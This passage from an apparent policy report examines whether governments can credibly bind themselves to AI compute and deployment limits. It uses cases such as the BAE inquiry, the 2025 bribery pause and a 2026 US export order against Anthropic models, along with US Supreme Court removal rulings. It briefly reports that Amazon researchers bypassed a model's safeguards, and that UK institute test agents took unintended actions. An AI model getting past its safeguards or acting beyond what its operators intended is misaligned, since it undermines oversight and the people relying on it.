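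AI laws also leave out much military activity. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and lets members exempt national security. California's 2025 law on frontier models excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, which implicitly excludes an army's internal systems.

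In the United States, the armed forces and intelligence agencies write their own AI rules under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum with a classified annex. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum whose accompanying guidance barred agencies from removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Congress endorsed the same principle in a 2024 law, which a memorandum cannot repeal. But foreign governments cannot read the annex to see what else has changed.

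### What the exemption is worth to a rival

A small military exemption can leave room for a very large training run. Suppose a country has five million AI chips and its armed forces control 2 percent of them, or 100,000. As in the earlier example, that many chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days. An agency that supervised the other 98 percent perfectly therefore could not promise that the country had stayed under a cap of 10²⁷ operations. If the cap were 10²⁵, a thousand chips would be enough to reach it in the same time.

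A government also has the most to gain from breaking a limit in its exempt military programmes, and the least chance of being caught. A model that finds flaws in a rival's military networks threatens that rival more than a customer-service chatbot does, and the people who build such models work under secrecy laws.

The exemption currently matters less for a compute pledge than one would expect from these numbers, because commercial companies train the most capable models and armed forces buy them. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source technology and to build their own where that is inadequate. A regulator that licensed every commercial training run would therefore cover most of the models the military uses. But the memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities to support AI "operating at scale", and a government with such facilities could move a training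 run there after the regulator refused to license it.

Military and intelligence use weakens a deployment pledge more, because a model that failed its release test could still go to an intelligence agency. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations against adversaries. This use is lawful and may be wise, but a foreign government would want a pledge to cover it.

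A civilian body can have authority over secret work if the law grants it. In Britain, a minister's warrant for an intelligence agency to intercept communications normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner approves it. An AI agency could have a few cleared inspectors confirm the total number of military chips and the largest run on them, without asking what the runs were for. Rivals could plausibly count each other's sensitive equipment, since American and Russian officers counted each other's deployed nuclear weapons on site under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. Such counts require the armed forces' agreement, and New START's inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

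### The BAE inquiry

The second way round an agency works even when its remit has no gap. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates large cases of fraud and bribery. In July 2004 it began examining whether the arms maker BAE Systems had paid bribes over the Al-Yamamah contracts, under which Saudi Arabia bought British military aircraft. Under Article 5 of the OECD's anti-bribery convention, which Britain had joined, neither national economic interest nor relations with another country may influence such an investigation.

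In late 2006, as investigators were about to obtain Swiss bank records, Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating with Britain on counter-terrorism and to cancel a large order for fighter jets. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the attorney general about the danger to national security. The British ambassador in Riyadh told Robert Wardle, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, that British lives were at risk. Wardle ended the inquiry on 14 December.

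Two campaign groups took Wardle to court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) that he had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling in July. Its judgment, quoted in B2fxxx's *BAe-Saudi corruption case* (2008), describes the director as "appointed by the Crown but independent of it". The Lords nevertheless held that he could decide that protecting British lives outweighed pursuing the case, as New Law Journal's *R (on the application of Corner House Research and others) v Director* (2008) reports. They did not settle whether Article 5 allowed this, because Wardle had said he would have made the same decision even if it did not.

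The Corner House (2008), one of the two groups, concluded that a supposedly independent prosecutor can do nothing to resist a foreign threat once the government says the threat endangers national security. That goes slightly too far, since Wardle could lawfully have carried on. But nobody had to dismiss him, change his mandate or give him an order, so a foreign observer looking for an override would have found only an independent official using his own judgement.

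The other members of the convention criticised Britain and sent examiners, but could not penalise it. Britain passed a much stronger bribery law in 2010. American prosecutors had opened their own case, and that year BAE pleaded guilty to making false statements, including about its anti-bribery measures, and paid $400 million. Other countries could make up for Britain's retreat because BAE did business within their reach, but a foreign prosecutor would have no such reach over a training run in a rival's military data centre.

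### The pause in American bribery cases

In February 2025 the United States paused enforcement of its foreign-bribery law without repealing it or leaving the anti-bribery convention, which it had pressed other countries to adopt. President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new foreign-bribery investigations for 180 days, except where the attorney general allowed one, and to review existing ones. He said enforcement was harming American companies and national security, and he based the order on the president's authority over foreign affairs.

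Prosecutors soon dropped the case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant, just before trial. In March, British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed a joint anti-corruption task force, so the SFO was helping to fill a gap the Americans had left. In June the department issued guidelines that resumed enforcement on narrower terms. They prioritised bribery linked to drug cartels, harm to American companies or national security, and required senior approval for every new case. By November the department had settled with a Guatemalan telecoms company for about $118 million.

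American federal prosecutors lack the protection of an independent agency, so the pause is weak evidence of how well such protection holds. It is better evidence of how far a government can depart from a treaty commitment without repealing anything. The damage was partly reversible, because a later administration can still prosecute bribes paid during the pause if it acts within the time limit, usually five years. However, a model trained while enforcement of a compute cap was paused would still exist after enforcement resumed.

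### The order that switched off two models

The United States has no independent AI regulator, but in June 2026 its government used an emergency power to restrict two AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a small group of cyber-defence partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company in a letter late on 12 June that "until further notice" it needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

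Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the Commerce Department had never used that power. The second was a regulation under which the department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

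Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently not treated remote use of software as an export, and that nobody had used the military-intelligence rule against all foreigners. Four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's requirements for public notice and consultation with other departments.

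The two sides gave different accounts of the reasons. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in question. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

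Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Some observers therefore suspected that the June order was retaliation, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved American organisations to use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and government researchers tested the filter. A customer that had sued over the order then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*,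 so no court decided whether the order was legal.

This could reassure a foreign government somewhat, because Washington evidently could honour a deployment pledge if it wanted to. The American executive stopped a widely used model on a Friday evening, faster than any agency that had to hold hearings and give written reasons could have. But Lutnick also ended the ban by letter, 18 days after he imposed it, and no law required him to show that the danger had passed. A partner relying on such a ban would therefore depend on his judgment at the time.

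The ban was also poorly suited to an international pledge because it left Americans legally free to use the models but cut off foreigners, including the foreign safety institutes whose testing a deployment pledge would need. Chatham House reports that the EU gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later. A rival would probably have seen the ban as an attempt to keep a dangerous capability at home rather than as restraint.

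### Writing the emergency into the law

Governments will not give up emergency powers over AI, and asking them to would be reckless. The usual proposal is to write an exception into the agency's statute. A minister could suspend a limit by written order for up to 30 days, and only the legislature could extend the suspension. The agency would publish the order within two days and send it to treaty partners at the same time.

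Other emergency powers have similar rules. Under the Treasury's emergency power over the Bank of England, an instruction lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. The Treasury has never used this power, which Parliament created in 1998. When British ministers issue an urgent interception warrant without prior approval, a judicial commissioner must review it within three working days and can cancel it. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that suspends certain rights in an emergency must immediately inform the other members and give its reasons. Many governments ignored this duty during the Covid-19 pandemic.

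The table sets out how the three decisions compare with such a rule.

| Decision | What the public could read at the time | End date | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE inquiry, 2006 | The decision, but not the ministers' letters | None | The SFO never reopened the inquiry |
| Bribery pause, 2025 | The whole order | 180 days, with one possible extension | After 119 days, with narrower enforcement |
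| Anthropic order, 2026 | Nothing official; Bloomberg published the letter four days later | None | After 18 days, by another letter |

The proposed rule would have changed the Anthropic case most, though it would not have slowed the original order. The reasons for the order would have been public within days, allies would have heard from Washington instead of from a company's blog, and Congress would have had to vote if the ban had lasted longer than a month.

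The bribery pause had two of the three safeguards, and they only partly worked. The public could judge the order from the first day and the pause ended early, but the department did not then return to its old policy. An AI statute would need to say that the original limit returns automatically when the order expires, and that only the legislature can change that limit.

The rule would not have applied in the BAE case, because no minister gave an order. The law would also have to cover persuasion, by requiring the agency to publish any approach from ministers about a particular licence, after a short delay if necessary. Publication would not have made Saudi Arabia's threat less frightening, but Wardle would have had to explain himself with Blair's letter public, and other members of the convention would have known from the start what had influenced him.

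Who can renew an exception matters as much as how long it lasts. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. NSPM-11 allows waivers of up to a year for agencies to keep using companies that break its policies. Officials must report each waiver within 30 days, but only to the president's advisers. These deadlines and reports help a president control the departments, but they do little for anyone else who needs to know what the president has allowed.

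An emergency order for AI should also state how many operations it permits, because a hundred thousand good chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, which is 26 times a cap of 10²⁵. The agency should test any model trained under the order before anyone uses the model for another purpose.

A treaty partner has little reason to fear an order that tightens a limit, as long as its own testers keep their access. The law could therefore let a minister stop a release immediately, as Lutnick did, and require the full procedure only for an order that loosens a limit. When the minister lifted a stop, the agency would test the model before the public regained access.

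None of this helps if the executive can use a different power. Lutnick had no suitable AI law, so he used export rules that Congress and the Commerce Department had written with other technologies in mind. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule on remote access to AI chips and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This unusually candid description shows that the office named on a decision may not have made it. An AI statute would have to state that no other power can authorise a training run or release that the agency has refused.

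Courts would then have to enforce that rule quickly. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, a federal judge temporarily blocked it early in the case. She issued her final ruling in late August, six months after the government first acted, and called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A separate case about another rule was still pending. A company that loses contracts can recover them after a final ruling, but a rival government would need a temporary order before the training run finished.

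## Whether the United States can still insulate an AI regulator

Congress could probably no longer protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal by the president, though a well-drafted statute might still stop the president from using other powers to bypass the agency. In two cases decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court removed protection from dismissal for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) but kept it for governors of the Federal Reserve. An agency that licensed large training runs would do work much more like the FTC's than the Federal Reserve's.

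### The ruling on the trade commission

A 1914 law let presidents dismiss FTC commissioners only for faults it listed. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one in 1933 without citing any of them. In 1935, in Humphrey's Executor, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that the commission merely aided Congress and the courts and held no executive power. Congress relied on that ruling when it designed dozens of later agencies, including those that regulate nuclear power and product safety.

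In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, and that a president can answer for subordinates only if he can dismiss them. He found that the FTC uses executive power when it makes rules with the force of law, when it investigates companies and rules on their conduct itself, and when it takes them to court. More broadly, he wrote, an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties."

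Roberts also denied that independence keeps an agency out of politics. He argued that officials the president cannot dismiss often become more subservient to Congress, and that voters who dislike their decisions do not know whom to blame. The point about voters is serious for AI, because an unelected commission that blocked a training run, and so perhaps let another country take the lead, would have made one of the most important decisions of the decade.

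Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the founders disagreed about the president's power to dismiss officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had since created independent agencies together. She noted that President Thomas Jefferson wrote that he had no right to interfere with the comptroller of the Treasury. In her view, a choice with such difficult trade-offs belongs to elected politicians.

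She also argued that the rest of an agency's design depends on protecting its members from dismissal. Without that protection, a president can dismiss everyone from the opposition party, even if Congress has reserved seats for it. A seven-year term gives little security if the president can end it at any time, and enough dismissals would leave a commission with only its chair. She cited the FTC itself, which had lost both its Democrats.

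Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Presidents now control all the powers that Congress once gave to independent agencies, and Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to take any of them back over a president's veto. Gorsuch wants the Court to limit how much lawmaking Congress can hand over. If other justices follow him, a vague mandate to keep AI "safe" would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a numerical cap in the statute.

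### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, the Fed governor whom Trump tried to dismiss in August 2025, stay in office while she challenges her dismissal. A president may dismiss a Fed governor only "for cause", and Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that he must first explain the evidence and let the governor respond. Courts can then judge whether the reason is serious enough and how closely it bears on the job. Trump can try to dismiss Cook again by following this procedure.

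The majority also held that the governors' protection is constitutional. The government had not asked the justices to strike it down, but Justice Clarence Thomas argued that it was unconstitutional. Roberts relied on the history of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept at a distance from the president. An earlier bank dated from the Revolutionary War, when the Continental Congress had printed so much money that the currency was almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands." Economists made the same case for delegation two centuries later, but so far the Court has accepted it only for monetary policy.

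The *Slaughter* dissenters saw no reason for the principle to stop there. A critic writing in Just Security called the contrast between the two rulings jarring and the history faulty. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities, and the other three votes for Cook came from the *Slaughter* dissenters. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have decided the constitutional question in Cook's case and saw "serious tension" between the rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

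The same report suggests that the Court might look for examples from the founding era when it judges the protection of other officials. AI regulation has no obvious example from that era. The nearest may be the steamboat inspectors whom federal judges appointed under an 1838 law, passed after a series of boiler explosions. But they came half a century after the founding, and their job was much narrower than deciding who may train a model.

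### Whether licensing compute is executive power

The AI agency described earlier would do all three things on Roberts's list: set the licensing threshold by rule, grant or refuse licences, and suspend runs or sue developers that broke the terms. Even if Congress wrote the cap into the statute, someone would still have to enforce it against companies. Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licensing work is the closest model, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power from removal without cause.

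Even under the old law, Congress might not have been able to insulate an agency that enforced a promise to a foreign government. Sotomayor noted that Humphrey's Executor would not have let Congress stop a president from carrying out his constitutional duties in war or foreign affairs. Refusing a licence to an American company is ordinary domestic regulation, but deciding that a rival country has broken an agreement, and lifting a cap in response, is much closer to foreign policy.

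The majority left some room for independent bodies that use no executive power. Roberts cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as help for Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is one example. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. A similar office for AI could collect developers' records, count chips and publish its findings.

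Such an office could not refuse a licence, and if a developer denied it access, it would probably need Congress or the Justice Department to compel cooperation. But it could do most of what the certifying agency discussed earlier would do, and a president could not silence it by dismissing its head. Of the designs that *Slaughter* leaves open, this looks the most useful to a foreign government.

Congress could also try to protect "inferior officers" from dismissal. These officials work under someone whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that Congress may protect some of them, and the *Slaughter* majority did not say whether that still holds. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks *Slaughter* leaves room to argue that it does not. Even if the protection survives, it would achieve little, because the Court required in a 2021 case about patent judges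 that a politically appointed superior be able to review such officers' final decisions. The head of the agency could therefore reverse a refusal.

Congress could also involve federal judges, who hold office for life. Since 1978 a special court of these judges has decided whether the government may wiretap suspected foreign agents. A statute could require that court's approval before the executive exempted a training run from the cap. The judges' experience with secret cases would help with military training runs, but it is unclear whether the Supreme Court would let them rule on something so unlike a search.

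### What Congress can still use

For agencies that do hold executive power, the Congressional Research Service lists several tools. Congress can require the Senate to confirm members, set a quorum (the number of members who must be present for the agency to act), require more than a bare majority for decisions, and prescribe procedures such as public notice. These requirements may make an agency act slowly or not at all.

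When an agency cannot act, the legal default determines whether a limit on AI training holds. Suppose a commission has five members, at most three of them from one party, and needs four votes to act. A president who wants to help AI developers dismisses the two members from the other party. If the law lets developers train unless the commission objects, the remaining three members cannot block any run. If the law instead requires a licence to train above a threshold, they cannot issue one, so the dismissals would stop the developers from training above it.

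If only a licence can lift a ban, a president who fires commissioners therefore makes the ban harder to lift. The law would have to require four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office, because if only three members remained, they could satisfy the fraction by voting together. Federal rules on temporary appointments do not let a president put acting members on an independent commission, so he would need the Senate to confirm replacements. He could nominate a sympathiser who belongs to neither party, and a friendly Senate might confirm that person within a few months.

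This design has drawbacks even for those who want a cap. Two members could threaten to halt the whole industry to extract concessions, or a series of resignations could halt it by accident. The courts might also reject the design. Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with, and a future majority might apply the same reasoning to a guaranteed opposition veto.

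| Tool | What a president must do to get round it | Override cost it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Find a replacement the Senate will accept | High if opponents control the Senate, otherwise low |
| Quorum or supermajority, with training banned unless licensed | Win confirmation for new members | Moderate, and mostly delay |
| Quorum or supermajority, with training allowed unless the agency objects | Dismiss members and leave their seats empty | None; it makes overriding easier |
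| Notice, published reasons and court review | Wait, explain and defend the decision in court | Moderate, and it does not depend on who runs the agency |
| Notice to Congress before a dismissal | Send a letter, or ignore the duty | Low |

The evidence for the last row comes from the inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside federal departments. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before dismissing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen without that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

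Required procedures look like the best of these tools. A president can replace the head of an agency in a day, but the new head must still publish a proposal, consider objections and give reasons that a court will accept. The 90-day notice period proposed earlier for raising a cap would likewise bind whoever ran the agency. These procedures can be enforced only if someone can sue. A developer that was refused a licence could do so, but when the agency wrongly grants one, the most likely plaintiff is a competitor, who may prefer to seek the same treatment.

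A president might also leave the statute in place but not enforce it. Congress voted in 2024 to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended that order several times. The app stayed online, and Apple and Google resumed distributing it after the department assured them they would not be punished. An AI company with a similar assurance could exceed a legal cap on training compute.

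Congress could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general, whom no president can dismiss, enforce the cap in federal court. They can already enforce the federal law on children's online privacy this way. States can also pass their own rules for AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But a state cannot make a treaty, and Congress could override state rules, so state officials would work best as backup enforcers of a federal cap.

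Together, these tools might produce an override cost of 2 to 6 on the earlier scale, though this is only a guess. That could be enough to protect a pledge about public releases, but it would be too little to deter a hidden training run and far below the 96 required when a government believes a lead would be decisive.

### Putting the task in or near the Federal Reserve

Congress probably could not insulate AI regulation by assigning it to the Fed, the one major regulator whose leaders clearly remain protected. Roberts anticipated this move in a footnote, where the Supreme Court declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy." Licensing training runs has almost nothing to do with interest rates, so a court would probably either strike down the new power or hold that governors lose their protection when they use it.

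Giving the Fed this job could also damage the Fed. Jones Day noted that several justices had raised questions about how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors are protected from removal. Every developer that lost a licence would have a reason to raise those questions in court, and a ruling against the Fed could weaken the independence of monetary policy too. The Fed also has no particular expertise in AI.

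Congress tried to insulate the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 by placing it inside the Federal Reserve and funding it from the Fed's earnings, so that no congressional committee could cut its budget. The Supreme Court ended the director's protection from dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. After President Trump dismissed the director in February 2025, the independent funding did not stop the acting director, Russell Vought, from telling staff to stop work and telling the Fed that the bureau did not need its next payment.

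### Who could dismiss whom under the current proposals

In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, quotes the post in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) and argues that, since *Slaughter*, any federal AI regulator would answer to whoever is president. His claim is slightly too strong, given what the Court left open, but it holds for every proposal he discusses for a federal body with power over developers.

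Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the most detailed proposal for a US AI regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The commission would have five members with power to investigate, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein is unsure whether they should also license models. He would in principle like the commission to be independent, but he thinks Congress probably could not make it so. As a substitute, the president could publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause.

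A president's promise to respect an AI regulator's independence would be unenforceable but not worthless. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, operated for decades as an independent agency by convention, although no statute protected its members from dismissal. That convention is weaker now that Trump has removed members of the privacy oversight board, whose statute is also silent on dismissal. The promise also would not bind the next president. A formal regulation would be a little stronger, like the one protecting the judges who hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

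| Proposal | Who would decide | Whom the president could dismiss | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Five members | All five | Rules, penalties, emergency orders, perhaps licences |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's department | A cabinet secretary | The secretary | A pause in development until the department exists |
| Senate majority leader John Thune's office | A federal official | That official | Could block a model's release |
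| Treasury-backed body | A body modelled on brokerage self-regulation | The Treasury official it reports to | Vetting of the most capable models |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | A body modelled on brokerage self-regulation | The heads of whichever agency supervises it | Review before release, at first voluntary |
| Gadinis's standard-setter | Private experts | Nobody on the board | Written standards, which outside auditors check |

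Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan in July 2026. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The process would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once it had been shown to work. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Both plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises.

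A president cannot directly dismiss FINRA's governors, so this model protects officials better than a federal commission would, but it protects their decisions less. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can reverse its penalties, and the president can now dismiss the SEC's members. Congress could not easily remove that supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot hold such power alone. A private AI body could publish a finding that a model is dangerous, but an official who answers to the president would make the final decision on the model's release.

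Gadinis would start without government, with a private body that writes AI standards and auditors who check that each developer follows them. The model is international accounting, where a committee of accounting bodies began writing standards in London in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the standards until the committee became independent of the profession. It did so in 2001, as a new board whose members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

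This is the only proposal with a record of winning the trust of many governments at once, and no single president controls the board. But in October 2008, as banks were losing heavily, the European Commission threatened to rewrite part of the standards for European companies. Within days the board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify assets so that some losses would not appear in their profits. Companies also benefit from following accounting standards, because investors lend more cheaply to firms whose accounts they believe. A developer gains much less from obeying a standard that prohibits it from training a model.

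### What exists now

The federal government's main testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it and gave it tasks that included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Neither change needed a vote in Congress. The centre can test models and publish what it finds, but it was not set up to license or block them. An administration can override it with almost no difficulty, so it does little to make US commitments credible, even if its staff are excellent and other governments value its results.

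On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced some deadlines in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

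All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) says the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londono (2026) is more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* and sees a path towards an industry standard, though some questions remain open.

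A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed the dates with the companies. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is one of his deputies. A few years ago, many lawyers would have been surprised to see a president put the head of an independent commission on his own task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the task force also includes the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of its launch on 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027.

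The accord gives foreign governments little to rely on. The companies made their promises to the president, who can release them from those promises without telling anyone abroad, and each company chooses its own auditor. The audits could still become useful if the companies published them and let foreign testers see the methods, because the auditors would then build a record before any treaty existed.

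### Industry money, access and staff

Bodies that presidents cannot control often depend on companies instead. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues from the history of financial crises that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, describes how companies could influence an AI body through its funding, access to models and staff.

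The closest parallel on funding is the credit-rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies whose debt they rated. Their generous ratings of mortgage investments helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can also have conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities can drift. An AI body would be more exposed to pressure from its funders than FINRA, which thousands of firms fund. If five developers funded the AI body equally, any one of them could threaten to withhold a fifth of its budget.

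Nguyen and colleagues would have separate organisations, with separate funding, set the standards, build the testing tools and carry out the evaluations. Neutral funders, not AI companies, would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry money would go to shared testing tools that every evaluator could use. A developer could then still influence which tools exist, but would find it harder to lower the standard it must meet.

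Congress could also make payment compulsory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, through fees it sets each year under a statutory formula. An operator cannot withhold the fee because it disliked an inspection. But Congress still decides the commission's total budget, so this arrangement protects the commission from financial pressure by companies but not by politicians.

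Limited access is a more immediate weakness. Outside testers usually have to get the company's permission for each release and sign a confidentiality agreement. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may be refused access to the next model. Hassabis's plan would eventually solve this by making review a condition of release, but it would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use. A statute could give the regulator access to those models too and forbid confidentiality agreements that stop it from reporting a danger.

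Few people can test the most capable models well, and most of them work for developers. If a regulator hires them for two years between company jobs, they will be judging their next employer. Congress could require a waiting period before they return to a developer, but a long one would deter many of the best candidates. Paying more than ordinary civil-service salaries, as the Fed and the SEC already do, would help. So would recruiting from universities and from the testing institutes of allied countries, whose staff have less to gain from pleasing an American company. These recruits would need security clearances, though, if the test findings are national security secrets, as Nguyen and colleagues expect.

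Secrecy also makes it harder for other countries to trust an American regulator. A body that holds unreleased models from every leading developer would be a prime target for spies, and if the intelligence agencies took charge of protecting it, they could end up controlling what it published. Nguyen and colleagues expect even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards.

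## Independence of AI bodies in Britain, the European Union and China

Britain and the European Union might hesitate to accept an American AI regulator, but neither has insulated its own AI bodies from politicians. Britain has a respected testing institute with no legal powers. The European Union has strong powers over AI models, but its political executive exercises them. China can stop a model's release faster than either, but no Chinese official can refuse an order from the Communist Party's leaders. The table compares the main bodies on five tests.

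| Body | Legal basis | Who picks its leaders | Who funds it | What it can compel | Reach over compute and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None in statute | Ministers | Central government | Nothing | Tests models that developers choose to share |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024; enforces the AI Act | European Commission | Commission | Documents, access to models, fines, recalls | Models sold in the EU; no cap on training |
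| EU national authorities | AI Act and national laws | National governments | National governments | Mostly changes to AI products | Little over the underlying models |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Party and government decisions, several laws | Party leadership | Central government | Tests before release, removal of services | AI services for the public; some influence over chip purchases |

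### Britain's testing institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the Sunak government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models before and after release. No statute sets where it sits in government, so a prime minister can move it at will. In July 2026 Andy Burnham broke up the science department that housed the institute and transferred it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also became responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator similarly sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

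Ministers also announce the institute's senior appointments. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) also names Leung as security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which gives her more influence over policy but also ties her more closely to it. In late November, the institute's directors warned the prime minister about growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They published the letter because he asked them to (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), whereas an insulated agency would have decided for itself whether to publish.

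The institute has nevertheless shown some candour. During the summer, its own test agents took actions their operators had not intended. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), reported in *Artificial intelligence update* that the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. A body that existed mainly to reassure foreigners would have had good reason not to publish them.

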